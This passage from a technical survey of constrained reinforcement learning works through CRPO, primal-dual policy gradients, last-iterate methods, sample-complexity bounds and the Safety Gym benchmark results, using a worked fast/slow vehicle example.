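| 5 | 0.269 | fails | cost | 0.182 |
| 6 | 0.182 | passes | reward | 0.269 |

From then on, the policy's probability of going fast alternates between 0.182 and 0.269. CRPO records only the policy at 0.182, so it returns one that goes fast 18.2% of the time, close to the best permitted value of 20%. No fixed penalty could produce such a policy. The run also shows that CRPO does not need to start from a safe policy.

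With a smaller step, α = 0.01, the policy eventually alternates between 0.214 and 0.231. CRPO then returns 0.214, which is within the tolerance but breaks the limit. As in the convex method, the tolerance effectively loosens the limit.

### What replaces convexity

The convex proof tracks the squared distance to the solution, but that argument fails here because policy values are not concave. Xu and colleagues instead use a different distance and an exact identity.

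The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best permitted policy π\* to the current policy π_k. In each state it is the sum over actions of π\*(a|s) log(π\*(a|s)/π_k(a|s)), which is zero only if the two policies agree. D_k is its average over the states that π\* visits.

The identity is the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford. The gap V_r(π\*) − V_r(π_k) equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the actions that π\* takes in the states it visits. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) minus the current policy's value in s. This is an equality, whereas convexity gave only an inequality between a slope and a gap in value.

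Combining the lemma with the update formula gives, for a reward step with exact action values,

α (V_r(π\*) − V_r(π_k)) = D_k − D_{k+1} + e_k.

For a cost step the left side is α (V_c(π_k) − V_c(π\*)). The error e_k comes from taking a finite step, and with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 it is at most α²/(8(1 − γ)⁴). In the first update in the table, the discounted cost was 5 and the best policy's is 2, so the left side is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. The divergence fell by 0.119, from 0.193 to 0.074, and the remaining 0.031 was the error.

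The rest follows the convex proof. On every cost step the chosen cost exceeds its limit by more than η, while π\* is within the limit, so each such step contributes more than αη. Adding up all T updates gives

α Σ over reward steps of (V_r(π\*) − V_r(π_k)) + αη × (number of cost steps) ≤ D₁ + Tα²/(8(1 − γ)⁴).

If η is large enough, we can bound the average gap of the recorded policies using the same two cases as in the convex proof. The argument again requires only that some policy satisfies all the limits, not Slater's condition.

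It also avoids the earlier problem with the random set of objective steps. Xu and colleagues show that in almost all runs every estimate of the action values is accurate, and then reason about each of these runs separately.

### The two theorems

The first theorem covers the tabular case, where the policy has one parameter for each state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, the optimality gap and the violation of each limit are both at most a constant times

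√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Xu and colleagues average over the random choice among the recorded policies. (The printed proof loses a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it substitutes the size of a step. The argument above gives an exponent of 2 instead of 1.5, and no dependence on the number of states.)

The constants are large. For the vehicle, the prescribed tolerance on the discounted total cost is about 643/√T, though that cost can't exceed 10. Reducing the prescribed tolerance to 0.2, the value in the table, would take about 10 million updates. If the error term in the inequality above uses the vehicle's own action values, about 1,000 updates are enough.

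CRPO needs about 1/ε² policy updates to reach an accuracy of ε. It estimates the action values by temporal-difference learning, where each step moves the estimate for one state and action towards the observed reward or cost plus the discounted estimate for the next. Each policy update needs about 1/ε² of these steps, so the total is about 1/ε⁴, the same as for switching with a fresh batch in the convex case. The theorem also assumes that every policy keeps visiting all states and actions. If the agent almost never takes some action, its value is hard to learn, and the 1/ε² steps per update do not account for how rarely the action is taken.

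The second theorem replaces the table with a neural network that has one hidden layer of m units. It assumes that a very wide network of this kind can represent the action values of every policy, that the input features are spread out instead of concentrated near a plane, and that very large errors are rare. The gap and the violation are then at most of order

1/((1 − γ)√T) + 1/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)),

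up to logarithms. The second term doesn't shrink with more training, and halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. As printed, the prescribed tolerance also contains a term proportional to m/√T. The violation bound lacks this factor of m, although CRPO accepts any policy up to the tolerance. The theorem therefore says little about the networks that people train in practice.

### Is switching faster than a primal-dual method?

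Xu and colleagues compare the second theorem with a 2020 result by Ding and colleagues for a primal-dual method that also used natural gradients. The bounds on the reward gap shrink at the same rate. But after T updates, the bound on the violation is of order 1/√T for CRPO and 1/T^(1/4) for the primal-dual method. Ignoring constants, reducing that bound to 0.01 takes about 10,000 updates with CRPO and 100 million with the primal-dual method.

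This compares two upper bounds from 2020 and 2021, and a better proof would probably improve the slower one. In the convex case, a primal-dual bound improved from order N^(−1/4) to 1/√N once the proof used the fact that the objective can beat its best permitted value by at most λ\* times the violation. The same fact holds for policies, because constrained Markov decision processes have zero duality gap. With accurate action values and Slater's condition, a primal-dual method should therefore also reach 1/√T for the average over its policies.

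Another advantage of CRPO, which seems more durable, is that every recorded policy has individually passed the test, so each one is nearly within the limit if the estimates are accurate. In a primal-dual run, the average can meet the limit even if half of the policies break it.

### Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small simulated control tasks, each with two costs. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for each of up to 200 steps. It incurs one cost of 1 whenever the cart is in one of five forbidden strips of the track, and a second cost of 1 whenever the pole leans by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height over 500 steps, and incurs a cost when it applies torque while either part swings in a prohibited direction.

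The baseline was a primal-dual method whose multiplier started at zero. Both CRPO and the baseline used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which is close to a natural gradient method with an adaptive step size. Xu and colleagues tried multiplier step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.01 and kept the best for each task, which was 0.005 for Cartpole and 0.0005 for Acrobot. CRPO used a tolerance of 0.5 on both tasks.

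Averaged over ten runs, CRPO's costs fell below their limits sooner than the primal-dual method's and then stayed almost exactly at them. The primal-dual method also ended within the limits, but it enforced them too strictly or too weakly during training and obtained less reward. TRPO without constraints obtained the most reward but exceeded the limits. Xu and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a table of final rewards and violations.

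Their explanation is that CRPO returns to maximizing the reward as soon as the costs are acceptable, while a multiplier that has grown large takes time to shrink and keeps pushing the costs down in the meantime. The curves fit this explanation, and the tenfold difference between the best multiplier step sizes supports their complaint about tuning. However, the comparison covers only one baseline on two easy tasks.

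In a further test, on Acrobot, tolerances from 0.5 to 10 gave almost the same curves. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the tolerance needs little tuning, but the result is harder to interpret than that. A tolerance of 10 allows costs of up to 10 above the limit, so the curves should differ if each run settles at the highest cost allowed. Perhaps they look alike because 10 is small compared with the costs of a 500-step episode. The same tolerance would be too large for a user with a limit of one collision per episode.

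### When constraints pull against each other

CRPO corrects one cost at a time, and lowering one cost may raise another. Suppose the vehicle must go fast at least 19% and at most 20% of the time, with a tolerance of half a percentage point. With the step size in the table, the policy alternates between going fast 18.2% of the time, which is too little, and 26.9%, which is too much. Every update is then a cost step, so CRPO never records a policy.

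In theory, a step on any violated cost brings the policy closer to π\* if the step is small compared with the tolerance, because π\* satisfies all the limits. With α = 0.01, the run reaches 0.198, which passes both tests. So conflicts between costs slow CRPO down but don't make it fail, as long as the limits are compatible and the estimates are good. With neural networks, neither the estimates nor the steps are that reliable.

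Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a practical remedy for methods that use multipliers. They compute the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of costs. If the cosine is close to −1, the costs conflict, as a minimum speed may conflict with staying in lane. If it is close to 1, the costs are redundant, and adding them punishes the same behaviour twice.

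At each update, gradient shaping goes through the costs in random order and keeps a cost only if it neither conflicts with nor duplicates one already kept. It then picks one of the kept costs at random and multiplies that cost's gradient by the fraction of costs kept. For example, if each of three costs conflicts with or duplicates the other two, it keeps only the first and multiplies its gradient by one third.

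Yao and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that earn reward for following a circle. The two-cost version penalises crossing a boundary and going too fast, and these costs tend to be redundant. The three-cost version adds a cost for going too slowly, which conflicts with the cost for going too fast. The table shows their results with TRPO as the optimiser. Each entry gives the reward, then the most-violated cost as a multiple of its limit, so a second number above 1 means the limit was broken.

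| Task | All costs added | One cost at random | Worst cost only | Gradient shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two costs | 284 / 1.01 | 362 / 4.51 | 331 / 1.24 | 330 / 1.20 |
| Ball, three costs | 262 / 1.09 | 654 / 3.66 | 14 / 1.32 | 310 / 0.93 |
| Car, two costs | 218 / 1.03 | 266 / 2.14 | 240 / 1.01 | 243 / 1.01 |
| Car, three costs | 34 / 1.18 | 220 / 1.99 | 37 / 1.01 | 176 / 0.65 |

Gradient shaping helps most with three costs. For the car, it got about five times as much reward as adding all the costs, and it stayed within the limits on average. But runs varied a lot, and the value of 0.65 has a spread of ±0.89. With two costs the benefit is small, and for the ball, gradient shaping exceeded the limit by 20%.

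The second column, which Yao and colleagues label CRPO, shows results for a modified version. This version always uses the reward gradient and adds the gradient of one randomly chosen cost, whether or not that cost exceeds its limit. The original CRPO uses the reward gradient only when all costs are within their limits, so the violations in that column are not evidence against the original.

The theory behind gradient shaping is limited. Yao and colleagues bound the average squared length of the chosen cost gradient by the sum of terms that shrink with training and G² times the average number of costs dropped per update, where G is the maximum length of a single cost gradient. If we ignore the multipliers, the chosen gradient is never longer than G, so the bound doesn't help once the method drops an average of at least one cost per update.

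### Breaking the limit in order to find it

CRPO takes a cost step only after a policy has failed the test. In the vehicle's run, every second policy has a cost of 0.269, about a third above the limit, for as long as training continues. These policies hurt no one in a simulator, but they cause harm if the vehicle learns on a real road, however good the policy that CRPO returns.

Lowering the threshold far enough prevents a single reward step from crossing the limit. With α = 0.05, a step from p = 0.131 leads to just under 0.2. If the vehicle starts below the limit and takes a reward step only when p is at most 0.131, no policy in the run breaks the limit. This requires a safe start, a bound on how much one step can raise the cost, and estimates accurate enough to trust the test. Published methods for safe training have much the same requirements.

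Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches its limit. In the notation of the convex sections, the method minimises

f(x) − ω log(−g(x)) for a small weight ω > 0.

For the vehicle, the objective becomes p + ω log(0.2 − p), which is largest at p = 0.2 − ω. With ω = 0.02, the vehicle goes fast 18% of the time. The barrier acts like a multiplier of ω/(0.2 − p), which equals the correct value of 1 at the maximum.

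A long step could jump over the barrier and violate the constraint, so Usmanova and colleagues shorten each step to leave at least half of the remaining slack. From p = 0.1, the next policy can have p at most 0.15. Computing the step requires bounds on the constraint's curvature and on the noise. The run must also start from a known point that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. With high probability, every point the method tries then satisfies the constraint.

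The barrier method needs many samples. Near the solution the slack is about ε, and the barrier's gradient divides by an estimate of it. If the true slack is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, the constraint gets twice its proper weight. To keep this error small, the method has to estimate the constraint to within about ε², which takes about 1/ε⁴ samples at every step. The total is about 1/ε⁵ samples for strongly convex problems, 1/ε⁶ for convex ones and 1/ε⁷ for non-convex ones. For ε = 0.1 the last figure is ten million, while the best possible order without constraints is 1/ε⁴, or ten thousand. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety requirement. In the non-convex case, which includes most policies, the method also finds only an approximate stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

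Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, choose each step by solving a small optimisation problem. Their method looks for the direction ξ closest to the reward gradient that satisfies

(cost gradient) · ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ a (b − V_c),

with constants a and β. The smaller the slack on the right, the less the cost may rise. If we treat p as the vehicle's parameter, with a = 1, β = 2 and a step size of 0.95, a policy at p = 0.1 moves to 0.187. A policy that already breaks the limit can recover, because the right side is then negative and forces the cost down. From p = 0.25 the next policy is just inside the limit. Above p = 0.45, however, no direction satisfies the condition, so the method can't recover from a severe violation.

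These moves assume exact values. For values estimated from samples, Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes are needed for the next policy to be safe with a chosen probability. With a single cost and enough episodes per update, H updates in a row are all safe with probability at least 1 − 2Hδ. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ must be 0.000025. If an episode's discounted cost can reach 10 and the margin for error is 0.1, estimating the cost alone takes about 226,000 fresh episodes per update. The margin depends on the slack and the step length, which both shrink as the policy approaches a solution at the limit. Each update therefore needs more and more episodes, and a user with a fixed number of them has to stop short of the limit.

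The method can reuse old episodes to reduce the number of new ones it needs, weighting each by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions. This weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step. If the policies may give an action a probability as low as 0.1, the general bound on the weight after ten steps is 10¹⁰, so old episodes help mainly when the policy has changed little since they were collected. The analysis also requires every action to keep some minimum probability in every state, so the agent can never completely rule out a dangerous action.

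Mestres and colleagues report that their method outperforms existing ones in simulations of navigation and Cartpole. Under further conditions, including that the estimates grow more accurate, the method converges to stationary points, but it isn't guaranteed to reach a global optimum. In both papers, "safe" means that the expected cost of each policy is within its limit, so a single episode during training can still end in a crash.

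## Primal-dual policy gradients and the deployed policy

CRPO records a policy only if that policy's costs pass a test. The guarantee for primal-dual methods instead bounds the average cost over all the policies in a training run, so the cost of the one policy that a user deploys may be far from that average.

### The update and its guarantee

The standard example is the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD), which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each update has two parts. Ding, Zhang and colleagues analyse the method more fully in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (2022).

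1. Combine the action values of reward and cost into Q_r − λQ_c, and take the same natural gradient step as in CRPO, with this combination in place of Q_r and a step size of η₁.

2. Update λ from the measured violation, as in the convex case:

   new λ = λ + η₂ (V_c(π) − b), kept between 0 and a cap.

Suppose some policy keeps its cost at least ξ below the limit. With η₁ = 2 log|A| and η₂ = 2(1 − γ)/√T, the average optimality gap over T updates is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T), and the average cost exceeds the limit by at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T).

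Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. With ordinary gradient steps instead of natural ones, Ding and colleagues proved only a rate of 1/T^(1/4), with constants that grow with the numbers of states and actions. That result also requires training to start from a policy that earns at least the best permitted reward, and such a policy usually breaks the limit.

The 2022 analysis also improves the slower 2020 bound that Xu and colleagues had compared with CRPO's. The constraint violation now shrinks as 1/√T in that case too, apart from an error that depends on how well the chosen policy class can represent the solution.

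### Swings in the fast/slow vehicle

For the vehicle that should go fast 20% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and the theorem's step sizes for 10,000 updates, each update adds 13.9(1 − λ) to the log-odds of going fast. λ rises by 0.016 per update while the vehicle always goes fast and falls by 0.004 while it always goes slow.

Training starts with λ = 0 and even odds of going fast or slow. After one update the vehicle almost always goes fast, and after 63 updates λ reaches its correct value of 1. By then the odds of going fast are about e⁴⁴⁹ to 1, and λ has to rise to 2 before they are even again. The vehicle then almost always goes slow for about 520 updates, until λ has fallen back to zero and the odds have recovered, and the cycle repeats.

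So the vehicle always goes fast for about 127 of every 645 updates, or 20%. The average meets the limit almost exactly, but hardly any single policy goes fast about 20% of the time. The run happens to end on a policy that always goes slow. After another 400 updates with the same step sizes, it would end on one that always goes fast, at five times the limit.

The theorem holds for this run, but its bounds are loose. It bounds the gap by 7 and the violation by 9, in discounted totals that can't exceed 10. The actual violation is far smaller, because λ adds up the violations and never gets much above 2, which limits the average violation to about 0.1.

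Smaller policy steps would smooth the swings but not remove them. The vehicle problem has the same structure as the convex problem f(x) = −x, g(x) = x − 1, where x and λ circled the solution. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object to average guarantees because an average can hide both oscillation and overshoot.

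### Deploying the average

One can make the average usable by deploying a mixture policy, which draws one of the policies from training at random before each episode and follows it to the end. This requires storing every policy from training. A network with a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes, so 10,000 copies take about 40 gigabytes.

A more serious problem is that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, as Lu and colleagues stress. If a manufacturer draws one policy for each vehicle it sells, a fifth of the vehicles always go fast. If every vehicle draws again before each episode, all vehicles have the same expected cost, but a fifth of episodes still have a discounted cost of 10, when the limit is 2. A single policy that goes fast with probability 20% at each step has the same expected cost, but its standard deviation is 0.9, compared with 4 when a policy is drawn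 for each episode.

Averaging the policies' action probabilities works for the vehicle, because it has only one state. It fails for the earlier robot with two doors, where the averaged policy earns only half as much as the mixture. Matching the mixture requires averaging the visit frequencies instead, and these are unknown in large problems. A network trained to imitate the mixture's actions approximates the right average, but its errors might make it break the limit.

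### Making the best policy unique

The swings occur because the vehicle's best policy jumps from always fast to always slow as λ passes 1. Entropy regularisation removes the jump by adding a bonus for randomness. The entropy of a policy in a given state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero for a deterministic choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. If the bonus has weight τ, the vehicle's best policy for a given λ is

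p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)).

With τ = 0.1, the vehicle goes fast half the time at λ = 1, 27% of the time at λ = 1.1 and 12% at λ = 1.2. The value λ = 1.139 gives 20%, so a single weight now determines the right policy, which no weight could do before.

The second repair is to regularise λ, usually by shrinking it slightly at every update:

new λ = (1 − βμ)λ + β(V_c(π) − b),

where β is the step size and μ the strength of the damping. (Practitioners also damp λ with feedback controllers.) The damping has a cost, because λ can now stay constant only if the policy exceeds the limit by μλ. Montenegro and colleagues derive what this amounts to. If λ takes its best value for each policy, the damped problem is the same as subtracting a penalty of (excess cost)²/(2μ) from the reward. For the vehicle, without entropy and in costs per step, the best policy is then p = 0.2 + μ.

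The following run uses both repairs, with τ = 0.1, μ = 0.01, β = 0.5 and costs again per step. It starts from λ = 0 and uses the best policy for the current λ at every update.

| Update | λ | Share of time going fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.400 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.797 | 88.4% |
| 4 | 1.135 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 1.132 | 21.0% |
| 6 | 1.132 | 21.1% |

The policy settles at 21.1% instead of oscillating. The damping causes the extra 1.1 percentage points, and a slightly tighter limit would cancel them.

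Less regularisation reduces the bias but requires a more accurate λ. At τ = 0.001, the correct value is λ = 1.0014, and lowering it by 0.001 raises the share of fast driving from 20% to about 40%. The steps on λ have to shrink with τ, or the policy starts to oscillate again. This is the main reason guarantees for the final policy need so many updates.

In 2023, Ding and colleagues combined the two repairs in a method that updates the policy and λ together, with the same constant step size. They proved that its policies converge to the constrained optimum. This guarantee is called last-iterate because it applies to the final policy, not to an average. They also gave an "optimistic" version, which corrects the circling by extrapolating from recent updates, much as constraint extrapolation does in the convex case. If the limit is suitably tightened, the final policy of either method satisfies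 the original limit.

### Dual descent, with and without an inner loop

Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which the table above illustrates. An inner loop finds the best regularised policy for the current λ, and an outer step updates λ from that policy's cost. The inner loop uses a natural gradient method that includes the entropy bonus. Each iteration multiplies the method's error by γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 22 iterations reduce it tenfold.

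To reach an accuracy of ε, they set both τ and μ proportional to ε. The step β can then also be of order ε, and each outer update shrinks the error in λ by a fraction of about βμ, which is of order ε². Ignoring logarithms, about 1/ε² updates are enough. Without damping, their bound is 1/ε⁴, because the dual problem may be almost flat near its solution, so a nearly optimal λ can still be far from the correct one.

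An inner loop is inconvenient because the user has to decide how accurately to solve each subproblem. Lu and colleagues show that a single policy step per update of λ is enough if each step starts from the previous policy. A small change in λ changes the best policy only slightly. At γ = 0.9, one policy step removes at least 5% of the distance to the best policy for the current λ, so the policy can keep up if λ changes slowly enough.

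The rate depends on how slowly the target must move. The policy lags behind the target by an amount proportional to β, and the regularisation amplifies the lag's effect on the final policy to order β/ε³. Keeping this effect below ε requires β to be of order ε⁴. Each update then shrinks the error in λ by a fraction βμ, which is of order ε⁵, so the method needs about 1/ε⁵ updates.

A sharper argument reduces this to 1/ε^3.5. Once every action probability is close to its target, the policy step converges quadratically, so an error of 0.01 in the log probabilities becomes about 0.0001 times a constant. That constant is γ/(1 − γ), or 9 at γ = 0.9, so the errors must start below about 0.11 to shrink. The method therefore solves the first subproblem accurately before it begins updating λ. With K policy steps per update of λ, the rate is 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), which is 1/ε^2.75 for two steps and approaches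 the 1/ε² of full dual descent as K grows.

After the last update, the method solves one more regularised problem with the final λ and returns the resulting policy. The user needs to keep only λ from the training run, because the entropy term makes the optimal policy for each λ unique.

### Comparing the last-iterate methods

Most earlier guarantees of this kind assume coverage, meaning that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. This assumption fails for a delivery robot that always leaves from the same depot. Lu and colleagues prove their results without it and compare them with results for other methods, including a dual method by Ying and colleagues and a primal-dual method by Müller and colleagues. The table lists some of these results for problems with finitely many states and actions. It omits logarithmic factors unless the whole rate is logarithmic.

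| Method | Policy-gradient evaluations | Coverage needed | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated dual descent | 1/ε² | yes | inner loop |
| Ding and colleagues (2023), regularised | 1/ε⁶ | yes | one constraint |
| Ding and colleagues (2023), optimistic | log(1/ε) | yes | one constraint, constants may be unbounded |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | no | episodes of fixed length |
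| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | 1/ε² | no | inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε⁵ | no | very small steps on λ |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε^3.5 | no | accurate first policy |

The logarithmic rate grows most slowly as ε shrinks, but its constant depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Among the other methods without an inner loop, the 1/ε^3.5 rate is a clear improvement on 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.01, that means ten million evaluations instead of a trillion, ignoring constants. NPG-PD needs only 1/ε² updates, or ten thousand, but its guarantee is for the average.

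Lu and colleagues first tested their single-step method on the vehicle problem with the limit set to 30%. NPG-PD oscillated for 1,000 updates, while the single-step method settled. They then compared their method with five other last-iterate methods on two small grid tasks with 21 and 25 states. It converged fastest and did not oscillate.

These experiments support the method more than the theory. Both grid tasks start in a state chosen uniformly at random, so they satisfy the coverage assumption that the new proofs do not require. The step sizes are also much larger than the theory allows. The grid runs used τ = μ = 0.0001. With these values, the convergence result limits the step size for λ to about 0.0000002 on the 25-state task, where γ = 0.9. The smallest step size that Lu and colleagues tried was 500 times as large. With the permitted step size, λ would have moved by less than 0.002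 over the entire run.

### Evaluations are not samples

All the rates in the table count evaluations of an exact policy gradient. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate each gradient from sampled episodes, so it can need far more episodes than updates. For NPG-PD, the 2022 analysis gives 1/ε² updates but 1/ε⁴ episodes.

The difference is larger for last-iterate methods, because regularisation amplifies errors in the action values as well. Lu and colleagues extend their method to policies that depend on a limited number of features, and keep the rate of 1/ε^3.5 only if the features represent the action values to within about ε⁴. If sampling errors had to be equally small, averaging would take about 1/ε⁸ episodes per evaluation and 1/ε^11.5 in total. At ε = 0.1 that is some 300 billion episodes. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all errors push in the same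 direction, although independent errors would partly cancel. But it shows that 1/ε^3.5 is not directly comparable with NPG-PD's 1/ε⁴, because it counts evaluations rather than episodes.

### How many samples any method needs

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) study how many samples any algorithm needs when it has a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. They consider two goals. Relaxed feasibility requires a reward within ε of the best reward the constraint permits and a constraint violation of at most ε. Strict feasibility requires the same reward with no violation.

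With S states and A actions, and ignoring logarithms, their algorithm needs

- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for relaxed feasibility, and
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples for strict feasibility,

where ζ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay within the limit. The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for problems without constraints, so a limit that one may slightly exceed adds almost nothing to the number of samples. For the strict goal they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The ratio between the two is 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). For the vehicle, where always going slow leaves a slack of 2, this is 25, but with a slack of 0.1 it would be 10,000.

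To see why a small slack makes the strict goal so hard, suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.2 per trip. The most careful driving costs 0.19 on average and earns nothing, while normal driving earns 1. If normal driving costs exactly 0.2, the vehicle can always drive normally. If it costs 0.201, the vehicle has to drive carefully on one trip in eleven and loses 9% of its reward. Because the slack is only 0.01, an error in the estimated cost changes the reward by about 100 times as much. Getting within 0.01 of the best reward without any violation therefore requires knowing the cost to within about 0.0001. If each trip costs either 0 or 1, this takes about 16 million trips. The relaxed goal requires an accuracy of roughly 0.01, which takes 1,600 trips.

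Vaswani and colleagues need only 1/ε² samples, while NPG-PD needs 1/ε⁴ episodes, because they reuse the same samples in every update, as Basu and Nandy do with their fixed sample for switching. They draw all the samples once, use them to estimate the transition probabilities, and run a primal-dual method on the estimated model. The method still takes a lot of computation, since for the relaxed goal it solves an ordinary MDP about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) times, which is a hundred million times before constants at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It also needs a table of transition probabilities, so it doesn't extend directly to a robot with continuous joint angles.

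The algorithm loosens the limit slightly for the relaxed goal and tightens it for the strict one. It also adds a small random amount to every reward, which makes the best policy for each λ unique, much as entropy regularization does. But these policies are deterministic, so the method must still return a mixture. "No violation" in the strict goal therefore means that the constraint holds on average over policies drawn from that mixture.

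Later work extends these results to other settings. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves a relaxed bound that grows linearly with the number of constraints, and the bound again applies to a mixture. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) treats undiscounted long-run averages, and its strict bound again grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

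Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, drop the simulator, so the agent has to reach a state before it can learn about it. For episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed goal and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one. They conclude that learning online is as easy as learning with a simulator. A matching lower bound for fixed-length episodes supports this for the relaxed goal. The support is less direct for the strict goal, where they compare their result with Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound for discounted problems. They also bound the violation during learning, but their measure lets episodes below the cost limit offset those above it.

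### Switching off the noise

A single randomised policy may still be unacceptable to a user who needs the same behaviour every time. The best deterministic policy for the vehicle earns zero reward, because the vehicle has only two actions. If it could choose any speed between 0 and 1, with a reward and a cost equal to the speed, it could drive steadily at 0.2 and earn as much reward as the randomised policy.

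Montenegro and colleagues study problems with continuous actions like this one. The agent trains with random noise, which it needs for exploration, and the user switches the noise off at the end. The agent can either perturb each action separately or perturb the policy's parameters once per episode and follow the resulting deterministic policy throughout. Their algorithm, C-PG, damps λ as described above and handles several constraints. They prove that its last iterate converges to the best deterministic policy under conditions on the noise and a gradient domination assumption, which ensures that a policy with a small gradient is nearly optimal.

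The conditions on the noise matter because switching it off changes the cost. Suppose the cost is the square root of the speed, with a limit of 0.2, and training chooses speeds of 0.01 and 0.09 with equal probability. The costs are 0.1 and 0.3, so the average meets the limit exactly. Without the noise, the vehicle drives at the mean speed, 0.05, and its cost is 0.224, which is 12% over the limit. If the cost were the square of the speed, switching off the noise would lower the cost, and the vehicle would be slower than necessary. Less noise reduces both errors but makes exploration harder.

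An alternative is to train a deterministic policy from the start. Montenegro and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Rozada and colleagues that does this, relying on randomness in the environment for exploration. The method may explore too little where the environment is nearly predictable, and it allows only one constraint. Its last-iterate guarantee requires about 1/ε¹⁸ samples (10¹⁸ at ε = 0.1), a rate Montenegro and colleagues call unsatisfactory.

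## Neural-network policies: robots and language models

The guarantees for policies so far cover tables of action values, exact gradients or very wide networks. Engineers training robots and language models use ordinary neural networks. They add a multiplier to a standard learning algorithm and check experimentally whether the limit holds. Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots.

### Safety Gym

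OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of robot tasks for comparing constrained learning methods. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the tasks and the first results in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The three robots are Point, which turns and drives on a flat floor; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs with three controls each. In each task, a robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets.

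The floor also contains things to avoid, such as forbidden circles, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator draws a new random layout for every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route. Combining three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities gives 18 constrained problems.

The cost is 1 at every step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the expected undiscounted total cost may not exceed 25, so the robot may be in unsafe contact for at most 2.5% of steps on average.

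Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), each with and without a multiplier. PPO is a simpler relative of TRPO that also limits how far one update can move the policy. They also tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. The table gives averages over all 18 problems on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1. "Violation" is the excess over the limit of 25 at the end of training.

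| Method | Return | Violation | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The multiplier methods removed 97% to 98% of the excess, while CPO removed about 40%, but the multiplier methods also lost most of the return. Nobody knows the best return that the limit permits on these tasks, so the table doesn't show how much of that loss was necessary. On Doggo, however, the two multiplier methods got only 0% and 5% of PPO's return. A robot that never learns to walk rarely bumps into anything, so a low constraint cost there is little evidence that the methods learned to act safely.

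Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and caution that better settings may exist. They also ran each problem only three times, which makes the smaller differences in the table less reliable.

### Why constrained policy optimisation fell short

At each update, CPO looks for the step that most increases a linear estimate of the reward while keeping a linear estimate of the cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. A bound on how much the returns of two nearby policies can differ guarantees that every policy in the run nearly satisfies the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still presents CPO as a landmark because it makes each update safe.

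That guarantee requires accurate estimates. Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed to stay within the limit on nearly all of the 18 problems, and they blame approximation errors. Their result contradicts the original CPO paper, and they suspect that its tasks were easier.

The same errors probably did less damage to the multiplier methods because CPO computes its penalty from scratch at every update. Suppose a persistent error in the linear estimate makes each CPO step leave the cost at 35 instead of the intended 25. The next update will miss by the same amount. A multiplier keeps growing for as long as the measured cost stays above 25, so it eventually compensates for the error, even if nobody has identified it.

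### The multiplier as a controller

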